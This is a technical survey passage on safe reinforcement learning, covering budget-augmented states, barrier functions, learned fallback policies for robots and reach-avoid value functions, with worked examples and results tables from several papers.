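An agent that must stay within a safety budget with probability 1 has to track how much of the budget remains. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state. This value starts at the full budget and falls by the safety cost of each step. Once the agent has exceeded the budget, it receives a penalty n at every step instead of the task cost. Any standard learning algorithm can then train on the modified task.

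In theory n is infinite, and if some policy still has a finite expected cost, the optimal policy stays within the budget with probability one. In practice n has to be finite, so the agent can again trade a small risk of exceeding the budget for a better result, as with any penalty. Raising n doesn't solve this problem. On a double pendulum, values up to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it, which the team attributes to numerical problems.

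On a simpler pendulum task, all three of the team's modified algorithms stayed within a budget of 30 in every test run, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it in some. The team describes these policies as safe with probability one. But each result is based on 500 runs, and 500 runs without a violation rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. In Safety Gym, a few runs exceeded the budget. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

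Giving the policy the remaining budget matters when runs vary. Without this information, the double pendulum's policy left much of the budget unused and performed worse. On the simpler task, where all runs started in nearly the same way, removing it did little harm. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 also produced a single policy that works for many budgets. But for obstacle avoidance with a budget of zero, the remaining budget stays at zero until the first collision, so it gives no warning and the method amounts to a large fixed penalty for failure.

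Sootla and colleagues also trained agents with a limit on conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share of runs, as an approximation to the almost-sure constraint. With this limit, training must also adjust a threshold ν, and only runs with a cost above ν affect the penalty. If the limit covers the worst 1% of runs, about 99 runs in 100 give the agent no information about the tail. The approach failed on a simulated reaching task. It was fairly competitive in Safety Gym, but a significant number of runs still went over budget.

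A policy that meets a tail-risk limit can still have very bad individual runs. If the limit on the average impact speed in the worst 5% of runs is 1 m/s, one run in 400 can end in a crash at 20 m/s, provided the others are free of collisions. If the cost is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 otherwise, the tail-risk limit reduces to a chance constraint. A limit of 0.2 on the average cost of the worst 5% of runs then means a collision probability of at most 1%.

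### Finding the unsafe actions first

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, avoid penalties by learning which actions are safe separately from which earn the most reward. Their barrier function B(s, a) is zero if some policy can avoid damage forever after action a, and infinite otherwise. The learner starts with zeros everywhere and, after each transition, updates

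B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + D + min over a′ of B(s′, a′),

where D is infinite if the transition did damage and zero if not. An action is thus marked unsafe once it has done damage or led to a state where every action is already marked. In a one-way corridor that ends in a pit, the last step gets its mark first, and further visits carry the mark back to the entrance. There is no discount, so a distant failure counts as much as a near one.

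This update does not use the reward. The team proved a result they call the separation principle, which states that the value of any policy under the constraint splits into its ordinary expected return and its barrier value. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximize reward over the unmarked actions.

With finitely many states and actions, the expected number of samples before the learner has marked every unsafe action is at most

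(L + 1) · (|S||A|/ρ) · log(|S||A| + 1).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, L is the longest delay between an unsafe action and the damage it causes, and ρ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. With 100 states, four actions, a delay of ten steps and ρ = 1%, the bound is about 2.6 million samples, though the team calls it loose. The learner can detect danger only after damage occurs, but it never repeats an action that has caused damage.

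A limit of zero is easier to check than a small positive one. Suppose an action does damage in just over 1% of tries. If the rule is "never", the learner can reject the action the first time it does damage, which takes about 100 tries on average. If the rule is "at most 1%", the learner has to estimate how often the action does damage. By the bound of Castellano and colleagues, rejecting it can then take about 1,540 tries on average, if the test is allowed a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an action with a true rate of 0.5%.

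### When a promise with probability one is possible

If noise has no upper limit, the agent usually can't guarantee that it will never enter a forbidden region. Suppose a robot hovers half a metre from a wall, and at each step an independent gust displaces it by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The robot touches the wall when a gust pushes it more than five standard deviations in that direction, which has a probability of about 0.00003% per step. Over 1,000 steps the risk is about 0.03%, but in a year at 50 steps a second the robot would touch the wall about 450 times. At a distance of one metre, a collision would be so rare that nobody would ever see one, but it would still be possible. In a closed room, the risk per step can't fall below some positive number, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

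*Sauté RL* allows normally distributed noise, but its guarantee also requires a policy whose expected cost is finite when exceeding the safety budget carries an infinite penalty. No such policy exists if the budget is zero and noise can push the agent into an obstacle from anywhere. Noise can also come from the agent's own policy. In the navigation tests of Paternain and colleagues, the policy draws each movement from a normal distribution, so an unlucky series of draws can always end in an obstacle. A designer can remove this randomness after training by always using the average movement, but can't remove noise from the environment, such as wind.

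When the dynamics are unknown, no number of safe tries proves that an action is safe. Castellano and colleagues show that the learner finds every unsafe action in finite expected time but can't determine when it has found them all. Determining that requires a lower bound on the probability of any possible event.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* makes this assumption explicit. It computes the smallest damage budget k with which the agent can safely take an action:

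k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of { damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) }.

The formula depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. The learner therefore only has to see every possible transition once. If each has a probability of at least μ, then

(1/μ) · log(2|S|²|A|/δ)

samples of each action in each state are enough, with probability 1 − δ. For 100 states, four actions and δ = 1%, that is about 1,590 samples per action and state at μ = 1%, and 16 million at μ = 0.0001%. The result is a statement in two layers: with 99% confidence, the policy keeps within its damage budget with probability one. The first layer depends on μ, which the designer has to assume. If something can happen less often than that, the samples may well not contain it, and the learner will treat it as impossible.

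## Two policies: one for the task, one for getting out of danger

An agent can try every action in every state only when there are few of both. A robot with a camera instead needs a learned estimate of danger and a way to respond when that estimate is high. The dual-policy design has a task policy that pursues the goal, a fallback policy that gets the agent out of danger, and a safety critic, like the one on the Indy7 arm, that decides which policy acts. Together, the critic and fallback policy form a safety filter, which designers train on examples of failure instead of deriving it from a known model.

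### Learning danger from examples

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, built the version with which later work is most often compared. Their critic estimates the discounted probability that the agent will enter the failure set after taking action a:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if s is in the failure set and 0 otherwise. At each step the task policy proposes an action. If its Q_risk is at most a threshold ε, the agent takes it. Otherwise the fallback policy, which the team trained to make Q_risk as low as possible, chooses the action.

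The threshold and the discount factor determine how early the switch comes. If a collision is certain in k steps, Q_risk is γ_risk to the power k. With ε = 0.3, the fallback starts five steps before the collision at γ_risk = 0.8, and 23 steps before it at 0.95. But when the team set the discount factor too high, the critic's high risk estimates spread over so much of the map that they barely distinguished safe states from unsafe ones. The team tuned both numbers by trial for the best ratio of successes to violations, so a threshold of 0.3 doesn't mean they accepted a 30% chance of collision.

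The critic and the fallback first learn from offline data that contains violations. For the navigation tasks, the team collected this data by placing the agent in various spots and steering it into the nearest obstacle. These violations are real, but they can happen under human supervision. Once the task begins, the critic and the fallback learn from the actions the agent executes. As in the experiments of Oh and colleagues, the task policy learns from the actions it proposed, even when the fallback overrode them.

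The team tested these choices on a simulated arm that has to pull a block out from among others without toppling any. The task policy rarely succeeded when it learned from executed actions instead. Performance was also much worse without the offline data, although 1,000 recorded transitions were enough. In a physical test, a delicate surgical research robot guided by an overhead camera had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. The two-policy method's ratio of successes to violations was three times that of the next best method, in three training runs per method.

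### Whose risk the critic measures

The critic in *Recovery RL* estimates the risk of the two policies acting together. A critic can instead estimate the risk of the task policy alone or of the fallback alone, and this choice can determine whether the agent switches to the fallback in time.

Suppose the car travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall has a task policy that never brakes harder than 3 m/s² and a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s². A critic for the task policy triggers the switch 67 m from the wall, and the fallback needs only 40 m to stop. If the two policies are swapped, the critic for the task policy triggers the switch at 40 m, but the fallback needs 67 m, so the car crashes even though its task policy could have stopped it. A critic for the fallback avoids this crash by switching at 67 m, although the switch is unnecessary because the task policy could still stop the car.

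Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, measure risk relative to the fallback μ. Their method, SAILR, overrides action a if

Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

where Q is the estimated probability of failure if the agent takes the given action now and follows the fallback from then on. The difference, called the advantage, is the extra risk of a compared with the fallback's own choice. If the car is already too close to stop, every action has a risk of one. A fixed threshold would hand control to a fallback that can't help, whereas the advantage is zero and the task policy keeps control. The fallback therefore has to be safe only from the states where runs begin.

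If the estimates are exact, the theorem limits the protected agent's risk to at most the fallback's risk at the start plus η/(1 − γ), where η is the threshold. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.01 adds 100 percentage points, which makes the bound uninformative. Limiting the addition to one percentage point requires a threshold of 0.0001, which is probably finer than most learned critics can resolve.

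### A fast robot among obstacles

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the main physical test of the design in obstacle avoidance. The robot was a Unitree Go1, which has four legs and weighs about 12 kg. It reached 3.1 m/s, whereas earlier legged robots that avoided obstacles mostly stayed below 1 m/s. The system has four networks, all trained in simulation.

The first is the task policy, which the team calls the agile policy. It controls the 12 joints directly and is rewarded for reaching a given position within seven to nine seconds, with a bonus for speed and a penalty for collisions. The team trained it with PPO among up to eight cylinders, each with a radius of 40 cm.

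The second network estimates a reach-avoid value, which is negative or zero if the robot will reach its goal without a collision and positive otherwise. The value is conditioned on the agile policy, so it predicts what that policy will do, not what the best possible policy could do. Learning it therefore doesn't require a search over actions. The team recorded 200,000 simulated runs and fitted the network to them. Its inputs are the robot's velocity, the position of the goal and 11 distances to obstacles.

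A collision signal that jumps from −1 to +1 at contact is hard to learn from. The team therefore relabelled the last ten steps before each collision with values that rise evenly from −0.8 to +1. Without this change, the complete system collided in 14.7% of simulated runs instead of 5.7%.

In simulation, the 11 distances come from rays cast horizontally across the 90 degrees in front of the robot. On the real robot, the third network predicts them from depth-camera images in about 9 milliseconds. The policies therefore don't have to process images, and a person can check the predicted distances for errors.

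The recovery policy, the fourth network, takes over when the value reaches −0.05. The system runs a quick search for combinations of forward, sideways and turning velocity that would bring the value back below −0.05, and picks the one that would take the robot closest to its goal in the next 0.05 seconds. The recovery policy then changes the robot's motion to match that combination. The team trained the policy from starting speeds of up to 5.5 m/s and let the robot touch the ground with its knees to brake harder.

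The simulated test had eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 m area, packed much more densely than in most of the training. The table shows averages over three training runs, each tested on 10,000 episodes. The speeds are for successful episodes only.

| Method | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy with recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
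| PPO-Lagrangian | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| PPO-Lagrangian with recovery | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 m/s |

Recovery cut collisions by 16 percentage points, but the share of runs that reached the goal rose by only about two points. In most of the runs where recovery prevented a collision, the robot still didn't reach the goal. Recovery was still a better tradeoff than slowing the robot through its reward. When the team halved the bonus for speed, the agile policy alone averaged 2.04 m/s, about as fast as the full system, and collided in 15.5% of runs.

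The exact threshold had little effect. Moving it from −0.001 to −0.1 changed the collision rate from 5.0% to 4.3% and the success rate from 78.0% to 75.8%, both within the variation between training runs.

On the real robot, the full system succeeded in at least nine of ten runs on each of three courses: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. In demonstration runs, it averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 m/s with people and objects moving in its way. Even ten successes in ten runs rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence, so these tests can't confirm the low collision rate found in simulation. The only collision in the corridor happened because the distance network missed objects in the poor light. He and colleagues warn that the value network learned from stationary obstacles, so something moving too fast for the recovery policy to react to may still hit the robot.

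The example of the two cars points to another weakness. The value describes the agile policy, and the search assumes that the recovery policy reaches the chosen velocity almost at once. If ice prevents this, the system doesn't detect the problem before it switches to the recovery policy.

### A fallback trained only for safety

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains the fallback to minimize the probability of ever breaking the safety rule, counting distant violations as much as near ones. Its critic measures the risk of that fallback. Goodall and Belardinelli object that the critic in *Recovery RL* can reject an action because of what the task policy might do later, even if a better fallback could still prevent the harm. As the fallback in *RECREG* improves, the set of permitted actions grows towards the largest set that the risk limit allows.

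The designer chooses a limit ε for the whole run and divides it into per-step limits ε₀, ε₁, … that sum to at most ε. An action passes at step t if taking it and then following the fallback leads to a violation with probability below εₜ. The team proved that the whole run then has a violation probability of at most ε, whatever the task policy proposes, provided the fallback's risk at the start is below ε.

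This seems slightly too strong as stated, because the fallback's own risk uses up part of the limit. Suppose a run has two steps, with an overall limit of 5% and a limit of 2.5% for each step. In the first state, every action fails with probability 4%, so the fallback acts. In the second, the fallback is perfectly safe, but the task policy proposes an action with a 2% risk, which is allowed because it is below the step limit. The total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02, or 5.9%. Adding the fallback's risk at the start to the step limits gives a bound that holds and is at most twice ε.

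The task policy also learns differently. Its Bellman update is

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)] if action a passes, and Q(s, a) = 0 if it does not.

The theory assumes that rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible value and the task policy has no reason to prefer a rejected action. If the agent instead lost one point per step until it reached the goal, a value of zero would make rejected actions look better than permitted ones. When rewards are never negative and there are finitely many states and actions, the values converge to those of the best policy that the step limits allow.

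Goodall and Belardinelli compared their method, *RECREG*, with ProbShield, which divides the risk more flexibly among possible next states. They gave both methods the transition probabilities. *RECREG* earned more reward on all four small tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on a grid world with a 1% risk limit. On a media-streaming task, it was safe in 95.1% of episodes, slightly below the required 96%.

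If the agent must estimate the transition probabilities, the guarantee requires it to try every action in every state a number of times that grows as (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is how many steps ahead a danger can lie and ε′ is the tolerated error. For 100 states, 20 steps and an error of 0.1%, that is about 40 billion tries of each action in each state, before constant and logarithmic factors. A version with a learned world model played the Atari game Seaquest from images, under rules such as returning to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. It outscored the other methods with a low rate of violations, but its guarantee depends on the learned model being accurate.

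### When the fallback's actions enter the training data

PPO and similar algorithms improve a policy by making the actions that preceded high returns more likely. They assume that the policy chose those actions itself. Suppose a walking robot stumbles, the fallback makes it crouch, and it then walks on and earns a high return. An ordinary update treats the crouch as the task policy's own action and makes it more likely. Because the task policy uses one network for all states, the robot may then start to crouch during normal walking.

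The usual correction weights each action by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of choosing it. A deterministic fallback has no probability density, so this ratio does not exist. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, instead leave the fallback's steps out of the gradient but keep their consequences in the return:

∇J = E[ (Σ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ), over the steps where the task policy acted) · return ].

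The proof is short. The probability of a run is a product of factors, and the fallback's factors don't depend on the task policy's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased for the return of the two policies working together. The proof requires a fixed fallback and a switch that depends only on the state, here on whether the robot's height and tilt are within set limits. *Recovery RL* meets neither condition because its fallback keeps learning and its switch depends on the proposed action.

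Daneshmand and colleagues also attribute this bias to relabelling, in which the task policy learns from its overridden proposals. This claim seems too strong for the basic gradient. If the fallback acts regardless of the proposal, the proposal does not affect the return, so its term in the gradient averages zero and adds only noise.

In their method, when the fallback brings the robot back to safety after k steps, the critic sets the value of the state where the fallback took over to γᵏ times the value of the state where it returned control. The task policy also imitates the fallback's actions, but only from successful rescues. The table shows the average number of falls during training on three simulated robots. The second row is a version of *Recovery RL* adapted to PPO.

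| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without fallback | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

CPO was about as safe on the first two robots but earned less reward, 1,153 against 2,698 on the ant. The table leaves out falls during fallback training. Including them shrinks the reduction in falls compared with PPO from 255-fold to 21-fold on the half-cheetah, from 43-fold to 2-fold on the ant and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on the Go1. A team that already has a good fallback, or can use one for many tasks, gets more of the benefit.

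### Switching too late

A critic can miss danger because its discount factor gives too little weight to distant failures or because its training data contained nothing similar. Raising the discount factor or lowering the threshold helps with distant failures, but neither helps much when the critic gives an unfamiliar, dangerous action a very low risk estimate.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a critic that estimates both the risk and how well the training data supports that estimate. The fallback takes over if the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold. Shithil and Liu set both thresholds before training, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. On their real-robot task, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty, and changing both by 20% altered the success rate by less than 5%.

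In that task, a Franka robot arm had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected areas of a circuit board. The fallback had learned from 200 recoveries that people demonstrated by remote control. Each method trained on the arm in three sessions of three hours each. With both signals, there were 15 unsafe events per session on average, compared with 32 when the same critic switched to the fallback based on risk alone and 56 with no fallback. The final success rates were 83%, 66% and 71%, respectively.

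Accounting for uncertainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The critic detected 82% of unsafe runs in familiar conditions, but only 57% when the team added distracting objects or rearranged the cables. The most common alternative, training several critics and measuring their disagreement, detected 43% and took about three times as long per decision.

### A fallback weaker than the critic assumes

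In most of the tasks in *Recovery RL*, violations happened while the fallback was in control, so the critic had detected the danger but the fallback could not prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the system could call a human supervisor when the critic detects danger, which only works if the danger develops slowly enough for the supervisor to respond. On the block task, a fallback that planned with a learned model of the physics did much better than one that reacted directly to the critic, perhaps because planning made up for some of the critic's errors.

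A weak fallback can also disrupt learning, as it did on the simulated ant. The ant's fallback completed only 70% to 91% of rescues in a replay test, compared with 97% to 100% on the other two robots. The adapted version of *Recovery RL* fell more often than plain PPO and learned almost nothing. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent keeps entering dangerous states, the rescues keep failing, and the agent never learns to stay away. Imitating only the successful rescues broke this cycle, and all ten training runs reached the target reward, compared with at most two without that rule. On a simulated two-legged walker, poor fallbacks caused about three times as many falls as PPO had without a fallback. The team therefore recommends measuring how often a fallback succeeds before training any task policy with it.

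### Switching back and forth

*Recovery RL*, *Agile But Safe* and *SEVI* each use one threshold both for taking control and for handing it back. This can cause chattering, with the robot moving back and forth across the threshold without making progress. Shithil and Liu report repeated switching early in training and list it as an open problem, although interventions became rarer as the task policy improved.

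He and colleagues reduce the wasted motion by making the recovery policy continue towards the goal where it can, and by rewarding it for a posture from which the agile policy can resume. Their robot still ran out of time in 15% of the simulated runs. They suggest this was mostly because dense obstacles formed dead ends, and propose giving the robot a memory or a rough route. Control engineers commonly prevent rapid switching with hysteresis, which here would mean switching to the recovery policy at −0.05, for example, and back only at −0.2. This leaves the recovery policy in control for longer, and it doesn't get the robot out of a dead end.

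### Learning to rely on rescue

A task policy that learns from proposals the filter overrode can come to depend on the filter. By the separation theorem, this dependence does no harm if the filter is perfect, but a learned fallback can fail each time it has to rescue the task policy.

SAILR discourages this dependence. When the fallback steps in, the task policy's training data records the run as ending there with a reward of −1, although the real agent continues under the fallback. The task policy learns to avoid being overridden, so the designers can remove the fallback after training. But the agent may miss good policies that would trigger the fallback. The loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the best policy triggers it. If that probability is 5% and γ is 0.99, the loss is at most 10 points on a scale where the highest possible return is 100.

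The penalty works reliably only if every state has at least one action that the rule permits. Otherwise the task policy may learn to collect rewards first and then incur the penalty. Wagener and colleagues probably saw this problem with a simulated half-cheetah that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A rule that checked only the height after the next action prevented every violation during training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe when run without the rule. Policies trained with a rule that planned several steps ahead stayed safe.

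A policy with a clean training record can therefore still depend on the fallback, and designers have to switch the fallback off to find out. When Daneshmand and colleagues did this in simulation, their ant policy fell 90 times, compared with 939 for PPO, and kept its high reward. Their Go1 policy got less reward without the fallback, which still acted in about 5% of steps at the end of training, so they treat the fallback as a permanent part of the system.

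## Reach-avoid learning: goal and obstacles in one value function

The value network in *Agile But Safe* predicts whether one particular policy will reach its goal without a collision. In reach-avoid learning, the value function predicts whether the best possible policy would do so, and training produces both that policy and its value function.

A safety value alone can't lead an agent to a goal. It depends only on the worst failure margin ahead, so a car parked in an empty field already has an excellent safety value, and driving off can't improve it. It isn't enough to also learn a second value, the lowest target margin the agent can ever achieve, and accept a state if both values are negative or zero, because the two values may assume different policies.

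*Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person with a bat who wants to break a piñata that a friend is holding. Suppose swinging gives a target margin of −1 (the piñata breaks) and a failure margin of +1 (the bat hits the friend), while standing still gives a target margin of +1 and a failure margin of −1. Considered separately, each objective has a value of −1, because swinging breaks the piñata and standing still protects the friend. But either choice leaves one margin at +1, so the person can't achieve both.

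The test can also wrongly reject states, because an agent that can't avoid failure forever may still reach the target before it fails. Hsu and colleagues deliberately keep such states, since some rules apply only until the agent reaches the target. For example, a car may have to stay out of a junction until it reaches a position where crossing traffic can see it.

### Deriving the equation

If a run counts as finished at time τ, its score is the target margin at that moment or the highest failure margin up to then, whichever is higher. The reach-avoid value is the lowest score that any policy can achieve with any finishing time:

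V(s) = min over π and τ of max{ l(s_τ), max over t ≤ τ of g(sₜ) }.

It is negative or zero exactly when s is in the reach-avoid set. Nothing after τ affects it.

To obtain a Bellman equation, Hsu and colleagues separate finishing now from continuing. Finishing now scores max{l(s), g(s)}. Continuing scores max{g(s), min over a of V(s′)}, because the present failure margin still counts. The value is the lower of these two scores, and since g(s) appears in both, it can move outside:

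V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over a of V(s′) } }.

Like the undiscounted safety equation, this one has false solutions. Suppose a robot's battery dies in a safe spot away from the target, where g = −1 and l = +1. The state no longer changes, so the equation becomes V = max{−1, min{1, V}}, and every number from −1 to +1 satisfies it. The true value is +1, because the robot will never reach the target. If a network initially estimates −0.5 for this state, it wrongly predicts success, but the training error there is zero.

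Hsu and colleagues therefore add a discount factor, which again acts as the probability that the run continues:

V_γ(s) = (1 − γ) max{ l(s), g(s) } + γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over a of V_γ(s′) } }.

The update is a contraction for the same reason as in the safety equation. For the robot with the dead battery, the only solution is now +1.

### Why the discounted value is cautious

The discounted value V_γ is at least the true value V in every state, so if V_γ(s) ≤ 0, some policy can reach the target safely from s. The true value satisfies V ≤ max{l, g} because finishing at once is always an option. Substituting V into the right-hand side of the discounted equation therefore gives (1 − γ) max{l, g} + γV, which is at least V. By the argument used for the safety value, with the inequality reversed, further updates never lower the function and converge to V_γ.

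By similar reasoning, raising γ can only lower V_γ, so the predicted reach-avoid set grows with γ. Hsu and colleagues proved that the predicted set approaches the true set as γ approaches one, if the true set has an interior and V is not flat along that set's boundary.

A safe corridor shows how much the caution can cost. Suppose the target is ten steps ahead. The failure margin is −1 throughout, and the target margin is +1 until the agent arrives and −1 once it has. The true value is −1 all along the corridor. In the discounted equation, the target has the value −1, and each step back from it gives V_γ(s) = (1 − γ) + γV_γ(s′), so the gap between the value and +1 shrinks by the factor γ. At the start this leaves

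V_γ = 1 − 2γ¹⁰,

which is +0.30 at γ = 0.9 and −0.81 at γ = 0.99. With the lower discount factor, the agent classes a goal that it could reach in ten safe steps as unreachable.

These are the numbers for the corridor that ended in a pit, with the signs reversed. The discounted safety value is optimistic because it counts a run that ends early as survived, and so misses distant failures. The reach-avoid equation counts a run that ends before the agent arrives as failed, which makes distant goals look unreachable. This happens from seven or more steps away at γ = 0.9, and from 69 or more at γ = 0.99. A safety filter based on this value would block some safe routes, but it would not approve dangerous ones.

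Hsu and colleagues found that starting γ at 0.99 slowed convergence so much that the network did not learn the value well. In one of their schedules, γ instead starts at 0.8, and the gap between γ and 1 halves after every 5% of training.

### A discount that keeps the sign

The schedule is unnecessary if the discount multiplies the margins themselves, as in the safety value of El-Hajj and colleagues. Reach-avoid learning had such a discount earlier, in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, developed it further. Leaving out disturbances, their equation is

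V_γ(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), γ min over a of V_γ(s′) } }.

At the start of the corridor this gives −γ¹⁰, which is negative for every γ.

| Formulation | Target ten steps ahead, γ = 0.9 | Target ten steps ahead, γ = 0.99 | Safe, but target out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | −1 | −1 | +1, but not the only solution |
| Hsu and colleagues | +0.30 | −0.81 | +1 |
| Li and colleagues | −0.35 | −0.90 | 0 |

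Success now requires a value strictly below zero. A later arrival brings the value closer to zero, so the policy also tends to reach the target quickly. The weakness is again precision, because at γ = 0.5 the value at the start of the corridor is −0.001, too close to zero for a network to distinguish reliably. Li and colleagues also warn that a very small γ makes the learned set too small.

Their new value is also easier for a network to represent. In one of their examples, the state is a position on a line, and it drifts away from zero. Under the worst disturbance, the controller can pull it left to the target only from positions below 0.5. By direct calculation, the undiscounted value jumps from about −0.5 to +1.5 at 0.5. With γ below about 0.99, the new value is continuous there.

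### Compared with summed penalties

Hsu and colleagues compared their objective with the usual sum of costs. In their test, a point moves steadily upward, can steer only left or right, and has to enter a target box without touching obstacles. The summed-cost agent received a cost of −1 for reaching the target and a positive cost for entering an obstacle. It learned a reasonable reach-avoid set only when the obstacle cost was well chosen, and even then its paths often ran close to the obstacles. The reach-avoid agent stayed farther away because its score depends on how close it comes to them.

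The difference was larger when two thin obstacles lay in the way. The summed-cost agent failed to steer around them when it started below them, even if each training run had ended at the first collision. The reach-avoid agent succeeded from nearly every position where success was possible. Part of the gap may come from the agents' different discount factors, which were 0.95 for summed costs and 0.9999 for reach-avoid. At 0.95, a cost 50 steps ahead has 8% of the weight of an immediate one.

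With γ so close to one, the reach-avoid value is almost the same in every state from which the agent can safely reach the middle of the target, so it does not favor short or low-cost routes. Minimizing cost on the way to the goal requires an additional objective.

### False successes

The theorem implies that a predicted success is always achievable. The experiments tested how well this held for neural networks by comparing each network's predictions with the outcomes of its own policy from the same states. A false success is a state where the network predicts success but the policy fails, and a false failure is the opposite.

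| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with tight turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with wide turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The car is a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer. It has to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. The lander has to reach a target region without touching the ground or the edges of the screen. In the pursuit game, one Dubins car tries to reach a target before another catches it. False successes outnumber false failures in every row, so most of the errors are on the unsafe side, even though the discount biases the estimates toward caution.

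One reason is that the theorem describes the exact solution of the discounted equation. Hsu and colleagues proved that Q-learning converges to this solution when it stores a separate value for each of finitely many state-action pairs and keeps trying every pair. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so correcting the value in one state can make it less accurate in another, and no proof guarantees convergence. The network's errors can have either sign, and the minimum over actions tends to pick an action whose value is too low, which makes the result too optimistic.

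The discount offers little protection against such errors, because the margin it adds disappears as γ approaches one. At γ = 0.9999, the value at the start of the safe corridor is −0.998 instead of −1, and a network error of 0.01 is five times as large as that 0.002 margin.

The test also differs slightly from the theorem, which guarantees that some policy succeeds. The test runs the learned policy, which may fail where a better one would succeed. An agent that has only the learned policy would still fail in those cases.

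The sign-preserving discount did not remove the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a policy for a drone that has to overtake another drone and fly through a gate, a task with 12 state variables. The policy succeeded in 88.9% of simulated runs from states that their network classed as successes, so one predicted success in nine was false. The better of two Lagrangian methods succeeded in 80.1%. On a highway overtaking task with ten variables, fewer than one in a hundred of the network's predicted successes were false.

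### Replacing the prediction with a simulation

Hsu and colleagues suggest treating the network as an "untrusted oracle". The agent checks the network's value by simulating the learned policy from the state in question to see whether it reaches the target safely. For the two cars, this reduced the false-success rate to zero, and the false-failure rates were 4.8% and 2.5%.

The zero follows from the construction, not from a more accurate network. With an exact simulator and no randomness, the simulated run matches the real one, so the prediction can't be wrong. If the learned policy is poor, the agent correctly predicts more failures. A filter can run the same check before every action, as the rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues does.

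In the pursuit game, a simulation covers only the opponent behavior it includes. To test other behavior, the team divided 50 time steps into ten intervals and tried all 59,049 sequences in which the defender picks one of three actions per interval, while the attacker followed its learned policy. In 33% of the sampled states where the attacker had won against the learned defender, at least one sequence defeated the attacker. In one example, the defender blocked the attacker's path to the target instead of chasing it immediately, and an unintuitive turn led to a state that the network had rarely seen in training.

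### Staying at the goal

The reach-avoid value doesn't depend on what happens after the system reaches the target. Suppose the target for the example car is the last 3 m before the wall, at any speed. A reach-avoid policy may enter this zone at 20 m/s, because the run counts as finished before the collision. To stop inside the zone, the car must enter it at no more than √(2·5·3), or about 5.5 m/s.

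A reach-avoid-stay task requires the agent to reach the target, remain there and never enter the failure set. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024) solve it in two steps. They first train a safety value H for the combined margin max{l, g}, which is positive whenever the agent is outside the target or inside the failure set. With their discount, H is zero exactly where the agent can stay safely in the target forever. For the car, this is the part of the zone where it can still brake in time.

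They then train a reach-avoid value with this region as the target. They use H as the new target margin, but inside the region they replace it with the original target margin l, which is negative there. H is zero throughout the region, so on its own it would give the agent no reason to arrive soon. The trained agent follows the reach-avoid policy until it enters the region, then switches to the policy that keeps it there.

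The team proved that, if training introduces no errors, this method finds every state from which the task is possible under all disturbances within the stated bound. An agent that stays in the target from some moment on must be in the region at that moment, so it has solved the new reach-avoid problem. Conversely, an agent that solves the new problem can switch policies when it reaches the region and then stay in the target.

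The method was tested on two simulated tasks. An air taxi with 18 state variables has to stop at a drop-off point in wind, avoiding a building and two other aircraft. A tractor has to pull alongside a moving combine harvester and stay there while the harvester speeds up and slows down.

| Measure | Air taxi | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid policy reaches the target safely | 98.9% | 100% |
| Reach-avoid policy also stays | 0% | 73.5% |
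| Reach-avoid-stay policy reaches and stays | 93.0% | 99.3% |

The reach-avoid policy performs the task it learned almost perfectly, but it enters the target too fast. In one tractor run, it began to slow down only in the middle of the target, whereas the new policy would have braked before entering.

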